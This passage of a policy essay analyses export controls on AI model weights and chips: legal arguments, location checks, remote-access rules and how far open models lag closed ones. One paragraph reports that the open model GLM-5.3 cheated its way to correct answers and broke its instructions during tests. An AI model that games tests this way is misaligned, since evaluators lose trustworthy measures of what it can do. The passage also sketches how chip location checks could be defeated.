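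The legality of the order depends largely on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

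Commerce could instead have treated some of the model's answers as exports. Instructions for making a controlled missile part are controlled technology whether an engineer or an AI model writes them. Just Security's article on model outputs describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers for information about military equipment. Each model produced information that would probably require a licence in at least one category, though nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. A private answer to one user doesn't count as published, even if all the model's training data was public. This argument could justify a control on certain answers, but it is a poor justification for denying a Canadian user help with ordinary tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

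The letter went further and treated any foreign access as a release of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had taken the opposite position in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), which said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

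The best argument for Commerce's position is that foreign companies can distil a hosted model by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it justifies a limit on bulk use better than a rule that treats every prompt as an export.

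The law review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for published software. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but had never been able to download it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, leaving little reason for a court to settle the question.

### Are weights speech?

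Any attempt to require a licence to publish weights would probably face Bernstein's argument. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned the US government that courts might find such controls unconstitutional. The group cited a line of cases that protect source code as speech, and argued that controls on weights could hinder scientific discussion.

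Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, thinks they are wrong about weights. He reads the *Bernstein* opinion as protecting source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights are billions of numbers that control what a computer does, and even a skilled engineer can't understand them by reading them. Borrowing an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, he argues that a file isn't speech just because people can learn from it, any more than a padlock is speech because handing it over may be the best way to teach somebody how it works.

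He accepts some exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, just as the government can't ban a video game merely because players never read its code. But most of them can use a hosted model, so he doubts they need the weights. Posting weights to protest regulation also expresses a message, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to that message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

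The strongest reply is that researchers do study weights. They use software to examine the numbers and learn how a model reaches its answers, much as a geologist examines seismograph readings that are hard to interpret by eye. Rozenshtein considers the comparison with scientific data but answers that most people use weights to run a model. He is probably right about most downloads, but a rule against publishing weights would also stop the researchers.

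Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government might still be able to restrict their distribution. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people make pathogens. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. For other kinds of licensing, American courts have required clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, none of which a secret letter with immediate effect provides.

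### China's draft catalogue

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, AI agents and clusters of computers. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write and modify malicious code to attack critical infrastructure.

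The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

How China would treat future open releases is less clear. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a company might need some form of licence before it publishes a new model containing restricted technology. If so, China would keep a legal check at publication that American law does not have. From the day of the announcement, companies had to register certain transfers. The public consultation ended on November 15, with final rules to follow, so the details could still change.

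| Measure | Weights already public | Unpublished weights sent abroad | Foreign use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US category 4E091 (2025, never enforced) | Exempt | Licence for models above the threshold, with exceptions for allies | Not covered |
| US order to Anthropic (June 2026, lifted after 18 days) | Not relevant; both models were closed | Licence | Licence |
| China's draft catalogue (October 2026) | Exempt | Controlled if the model contains restricted technology | Not covered |

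### What export law can still reach

Neither government's general rules cover weights that are already public, so those rules can restrict the file itself only before release. But a company subject to American law can avoid that restriction by publishing the weights. Under category 4E091, officials could have stopped the company from selling unpublished weights to a customer in Dubai, but not from posting the same weights on Hugging Face.

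Congress or BIS could close this gap by making dangerous model weights a third exception to the exemption for published information. The rule would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and it would need a better test of danger than the number of operations used in training. It would also have little effect on a Chinese developer that had no reason to obey it.

Once a file has been published, the chokepoints Khawam has in mind must lie elsewhere, and chips are the obvious candidate. The November 2026 rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS attached the condition to the chips, which are plainly exports, so it did not have to argue that remote use is also an export.

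Governments can also act against companies and people. In July 2026, Uren expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Listing a company can hamper its next model but doesn't affect weights it has already published. American law also generally forbids Americans to knowingly help foreign weapons programmes, even if they share only public information. An engineer who helped such a programme adapt an open-weight model could therefore be breaking the law, even though anyone may download the model.

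Export law is also limited to transfers abroad or to foreigners. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that controls on open models would do little about misuse at home. They would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and foreigners could evade the checks through theft or a middleman. The article instead recommends tiered release based on an assessment of each model. Export controls are much better suited to staying ahead of a rival state than to keeping a weapon from terrorists, who may live in the country where the model was made.

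A safety review before release would address both foreign and domestic attackers, but the American government has so far relied on voluntary reviews. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August 2026 that the new review framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, officials review hosted models but not the models that can't be recalled after release. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, too, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

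## The physical bottlenecks that remain for AI

Running published weights takes chips and electricity, which nobody can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and add up their speeds. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps in chip production.

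Detection depends heavily on scale. A hall with 30,000 chips is hard to hide, but a rack with eight looks like ordinary office equipment.

### From the lithography machine to the power station

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The company ships a few dozen a year, at around $200 million or more each, and the Dutch government has never let ASML export one to China. This control acts slowly, because it affects chips that a factory would have made years later, but it is hard to get around. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made working chips with it. The older machines that China was allowed to buy need spare parts and servicing, which governments can also block.

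The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. A control at this step can stop a Chinese company from getting its own designs made, but only if the factory knows who the chips are for. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made parts inside AI processors from Huawei, which was barred from ordering them. Another Chinese design firm had apparently ordered the parts, more than two million of them by one estimate. American rules now treat an advanced chip as restricted unless the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November rule left factories with fewer ways to show this.

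AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, so Chinese chip designers may run short of memory even when they can get processors made.

Nvidia designs well over half of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. A chip design is a file, like a bomb's blueprint, so the finished chip is what's scarce at this step. Controls on finished chips can be more selective than controls on lithography, because officials can approve one customer and refuse another.

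Most chips end up in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about three-fifths of the cloud computing market, and many smaller companies, known as neoclouds, rent out AI chips. A data centre's operator can cut off a customer long after the chips have been sold, which a chip factory can't do.

Electricity is the least concentrated input. An AI chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home. The largest AI sites draw around a gigawatt, enough for roughly 700,000 such chips. No other country can withhold electricity from China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. But heavy power use makes a large site easier to find.

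### Training, one copy and a million copies

How much these chokepoints matter depends on what somebody wants to do with the chips. Consider a model that uses 50 billion of its weights to produce each token, or piece of a word. (Many large models have far more weights than this but use only some of them at a time.) Each of these "active" weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about

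2 × 50 × 10⁹ = 10¹¹ operations.

If a million copies of the model each produce 100 tokens a second, together they need

10⁶ × 100 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips are often idle until data arrives. At 30% use, each does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the million copies need about 33,000 chips and 47 megawatts of power.

Slow memory can raise these figures considerably. A chip has to fetch the active weights from memory for each token it calculates. At one byte per weight, the active weights take up 50 gigabytes. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can fetch them 96 times a second. If each chip served one user at a time, it would produce at most 96 tokens a second and leave 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and the million copies would need about a million chips.

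Providers avoid most of this waste by handling many requests together, so that a chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. But each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip has to reread for every token. If this store is 5 gigabytes for a long task, a copy producing 100 tokens a second uses 500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An H200 could serve fewer than ten such copies, no matter how fast it does arithmetic, so a million copies would need more than 100,000 chips.

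A large training run takes a similar amount of hardware. Training uses chips more efficiently, at perhaps 40% of their peak speed, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the run would cost about $210 million.

Running a single copy is much easier. At 100 tokens a second, the example model needs only about 3% of one chip's arithmetic capacity. Memory is the larger problem, because the server has to hold all the weights, even those it isn't using for the current token. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would need the memory of twelve H200s. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost $192 an hour at the same rental price, and they could serve many users at once.

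A patient attacker may not need AI chips. A server can hold the weights in ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. In January 2025 a hobbyist ran DeepSeek's R1 this way at six to eight tokens a second, on a computer that cost about $6,000. The same approach would now cost much more for Kimi K3, because memory prices have risen and the model is about twice as large as R1. At six tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer would take nearly half an hour, which would frustrate a programmer but hardly matter to someone who plans to spend months growing a virus.

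| Task | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10²⁶ operations in three months | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Training with 10²⁵ operations in three months | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| A million copies of the example model | 33,000 to more than 100,000 | 47 to 146 megawatts |
| Kimi K3 on the recommended hardware | 64 | 0.09 megawatts |
| One slow copy on an ordinary server | None | About 1 kilowatt |

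### What controls on sales have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the controls at the start of 2026 and tightened them again at the end. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips, including the H200. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each chip model to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

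BIS then approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of these chips are about as fast as an H200, they could run 26 million copies of the example model. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

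Few of those chips seem to have arrived. The records marked them as approved but not shipped, and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. This was partly because China had imposed its own limits, as it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

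Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

The legal chip trade in 2026 is a poor test of American export controls, because for much of the year China rejected chips that Washington would have let it buy. It does show that a buyer who expects to be cut off will look for another supplier, which weakens the chokepoint over time.

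Smugglers have also supplied many chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, or fewer if many were newer models, which use more power. This is one firm's estimate and may include some chips that arrived legally.

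Either estimate would count as a serious failure in nuclear inspection. The IAEA's accounting is meant to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235, whereas nobody knows to within 100,000 how many restricted chips are in China. Chips are as countable as uranium, but no agency keeps track of where they are, and buyers can resell them without telling anyone.

The controls have still had some effect. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. But Chinese developers have kept publishing strong open-weight models. The controls have probably done more to limit how many large experiments these companies can run and how many customers they can serve than to prevent them from training good models.

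### Checking where a chip is

A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require restricted chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance is at most

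d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional location software that relies partly on these response times.

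The chip's owner could defeat the check by extracting the key, which is part of the chip's root of trust, and using it to answer from a computer in the permitted country. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors with cheap equipment. But each extracted key works for only one chip, whereas stolen model weights can be copied repeatedly. Smuggling 33,000 chips this way would take 33,000 extractions, unless the smuggler found a software flaw that worked on all of them.

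A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. The server would detect that they had stopped responding but could not locate them. If a missing response led to an inspection or a refusal to sell that customer more chips, the check could still deter companies that need regular supplies.

### Renting instead of buying

Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, a requirement BIS restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet, without smuggling any.

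BIS tried to close this gap with the rule of November 19. Its licence requirement applies to any data centre, anywhere, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

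At 40% utilisation, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about a year for 10²⁵. They could also run about 23,000 copies of the example model. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are linked to work as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two neighbouring buildings. It might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. That would suit running a model, since each copy can work alone, but not training one, because the chips must constantly exchange results. The rule is better suited to limiting the training of models than the running of them.

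Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says lawmakers are asking whether the government mishandled its investigation of the company.

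The first effects were larger than the rule required. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Thousands of Nvidia's newer B300 chips went up for resale, and the price of renting one fell by about 7% in a month. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut them off, so it is too early to say how much computing power Chinese developers will lose.

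Renting also gives governments a kind of oversight that a sale doesn't. The owner of a data centre knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and can switch the chips off. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, so that auditors could check how many chip-hours go into making models more capable. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

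Such records are much more useful for watching a large AI developer than for finding a terrorist. The 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 are about 8% of the November threshold, which wouldn't cover an attacker outside China's reach anyway. Plenty of start-ups and university laboratories rent that many chips. A cloud company could check all their identities, much as DNA suppliers check their customers, but attackers would be rare among a very large number of ordinary users.

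### When a smaller training run is enough

Many laws and proposals use the number of training operations to decide which models need scrutiny. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶, as did the American category for model weights that never came into force. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

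His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which the European Union's AI Act already uses for its strictest category of general-purpose models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

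Lowering the threshold covers more models but weakens the physical bottleneck. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 chips for three months and costs roughly $21 million at $3 per chip-hour, so many more companies could afford it, and it would be easier to hide. The threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improve, and would eventually cover ordinary businesses.

Proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips face a serious problem if frontier models need less computing power than people thought. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that one such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share algorithmic advances, on the assumption that only monitored clusters would be big enough to exploit them. If less computing power is needed, an unmonitored cluster may soon be big enough too.

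Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computation the most dangerous models need. Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models, and the strongest may well have used more. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could do the same with a third as many. A secret project would then still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. These figures are guesses, but the reply is reasonable. If it is right, the agreement would work for longer, but the problem would remain.

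Kaplan, who emphasized algorithms, also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms because they have to test each idea by training models with it, and most ideas fail. The final training run uses only a small part of the total compute, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and C the computing power available for experiments, the rate of progress is proportional to

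L^0.55 × C^0.45.

If AI systems gave a company ten times as much research labour, its progress would be about 3.5 times as fast with the same chips, and ten times as fast if it also had ten times the chips. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in computing power, and concludes that limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's figure suggests. The exponents are rough, but the argument holds as long as labour can't fully replace experiments.

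A shortage of chips slows the discovery of better algorithms, but it does much less to stop others from using an algorithm they have learned about. Many improvements, however, work better in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A group with few chips that copies a leading company's methods may therefore gain less from them than the company did.

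### What a shortage of chips can limit

Chip controls work best against projects that need tens of thousands of chips for months, such as training a frontier model, automating AI research, or running millions of AI agents for an army or a surveillance system. These projects also need a large site, a lot of electricity and continuing supplies from a few companies. Smuggling weakens the controls, but a state that gets half the chips it wanted can still do only about half as much.

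Cyberattacks are hard to limit this way because even a large one needs few chips. By the earlier arithmetic, an attack with 1,000 agents needs only 33 to 104 chips, which rent for about $100 to $300 an hour in total. A criminal gang could afford that, and might rent the chips through a shell company or break into somebody else's server. Checks on cloud customers might catch a careless gang, but limits on chip exports would hardly affect an attack of this size.

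Once a model's weights are public, chips are scarcely a barrier to one person who wants its advice on a biological weapon. Any control strict enough to stop that person from running one slow copy would have to cover ordinary servers, and so would apply to most of the world's businesses.

Even when attackers and defenders have the same model weights, the number of chips each has determines how many copies it can run. A software company with 33,000 chips can have a thousand times as many agents searching its programs for flaws as a gang with 33 chips. Extra chips help defenders much less against a biologist who needs only one good answer from a model to do harm.

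## How much time restriction buys, and who uses it

Someone who needs only one copy of a dangerous model can probably find the hardware to run it. The main obstacle is the months or years before anyone publishes a model with the ability that person wants. Researchers have estimated this delay by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Measuring the gap

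For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1.

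The lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models with 337 points, and by then it was 93 days behind the closed models. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

These figures don't quite measure how long a closed model's abilities stay exclusive. If the best closed model scores 300 in May and 340 in September, an open model that scores 305 in November counts as two months behind, although no open model yet matches September's. Using its own mix of tests, SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The figures can also overstate a closed model's lead. Ergo took 175 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level four weeks earlier, so Fable 5's lead lasted 148 days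 at most.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one for which α(C − D) is 2 scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They could then compare two models that had never taken the same test. With an index of this kind, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models at three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put it at four.

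The method treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is wrong. Open models are further behind on some tasks than on others, so estimates of the lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. The private benchmarks probably give a better estimate, because public questions can get into a model's training data and developers can tune their models to them.

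Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. By this measure, open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

For hacking, the most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few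 such networks and they have no active defenders. For open models released during most of 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months, so the four-month gap is below that range and the seven-month gap is near its low end.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index produced a similar result in October 2026. The best open model by then, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between the scores of two closed models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

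| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4–5 months |
| Attacks on a simulated network | AISI | Just under 7 months |
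| Cybersecurity index | Mantell and Stewart | 6–7 months |

These figures are for the largest open models, which need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Judging by test results, the chip shortage described earlier therefore delays a patient individual by at most a few extra months. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer.

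### Good scores and useful work

Large open models may also be less useful than their scores suggest. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model was good enough to replace the staff. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but Mantell and Stewart report that open models struggled even with those.

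Some high scores also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, although it also succeeded at multi-stage attacks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training models directly on user feedback. A company that publishes its weights and lets others run the model gets much less of that feedback.

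For an attacker, though, the lag may be shorter than the tests suggest. A closed model that could plan an attack is little use to an attacker if it refuses their requests, whereas safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers asked again. A determined attacker would also work to get the best performance out of an open model, and AISI made no special effort to do so.

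Open models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A criminal using an open model can therefore afford many more attempts, even if each one achieves less.

Forecasts of the lag have proved unreliable. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on several important benchmarks, but it was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than at general tasks, so it did not prove him wrong. GLM-5.3 challenged his estimate more seriously. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August it scored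 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, more than Fable 5.

### The cost of catching up

How long a restriction can last also depends on how fast training becomes more efficient, the trend behind Toner's objection to nonproliferation. If training costs K today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, matching the same model after t years costs

K ÷ gᵗ

Ho and colleagues estimate that g is about 6. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100 million ÷ 6³, or about $460,000, in three years.

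Other estimates of g vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. An earlier study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the necessary computing power halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Cost of the $100 million run after three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
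|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5 million | 6.6 years |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 | $460,000 | 2.6 years |
| 60 | $460 | 1.1 years |

The $460,000 figure assumes that progress continues at the same rate and is as fast for the dangerous ability as for the tests used to measure it. It also assumes that the newcomer knows the better methods, many of which companies keep secret, and that these work as well in small training runs as in large ones. The figure covers only the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments, so the real cost would be several times higher. But it also assumes that the price of computing power stays the same. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the figure would fall to about $210,000.

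At the rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agreement that stopped everyone from publishing such a model would keep it out of reach of a group with $1 million for roughly two and a half to seven years. Without an agreement, the ability becomes public as soon as one capable developer releases it, which has lately taken months. This is a good argument for restriction by agreement, particularly in biology, where a few years might be enough to build better defences. It gives little support to one country restricting models by itself, or to restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

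### Catching up without a leaked file

Competitors have matched closed models without stealing their weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Copying helps trailing companies catch up, as the race to match o1 showed. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders can copy its ideas too. Invention probably doesn't help trailing companies catch up, since the leaders have more chips for experiments and can pay researchers more.

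Distillation helps the followers most because it mainly transfers ability from stronger models to weaker ones. A few billion tokens of a strong model's answers can be enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere, which would help explain why open models disappoint in real work.

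In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. If so, Claude's answers could have improved MiniMax's models a good deal. But distillation cannot account for all of these companies' progress, because models learn to carry out long tasks largely by trial and error, and a company has to do that training itself.

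A developer can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, limiting each customer's use, closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data, or offering its best model only to selected customers. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital expects such measures to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to stop it (*America's Open-Model Paradox*). That seems right, because a distiller's requests can look like any other heavy user's, and a company that loses one set of accounts can buy access through a reseller.

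GLM-5.3 suggests that there are limits to how much even a very selective release can slow other developers. Z.ai released it less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Z.ai had little opportunity to distil it. Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting the model practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 may also have learned from other closed models, but Z.ai evidently did not need general access to Mythos Preview.

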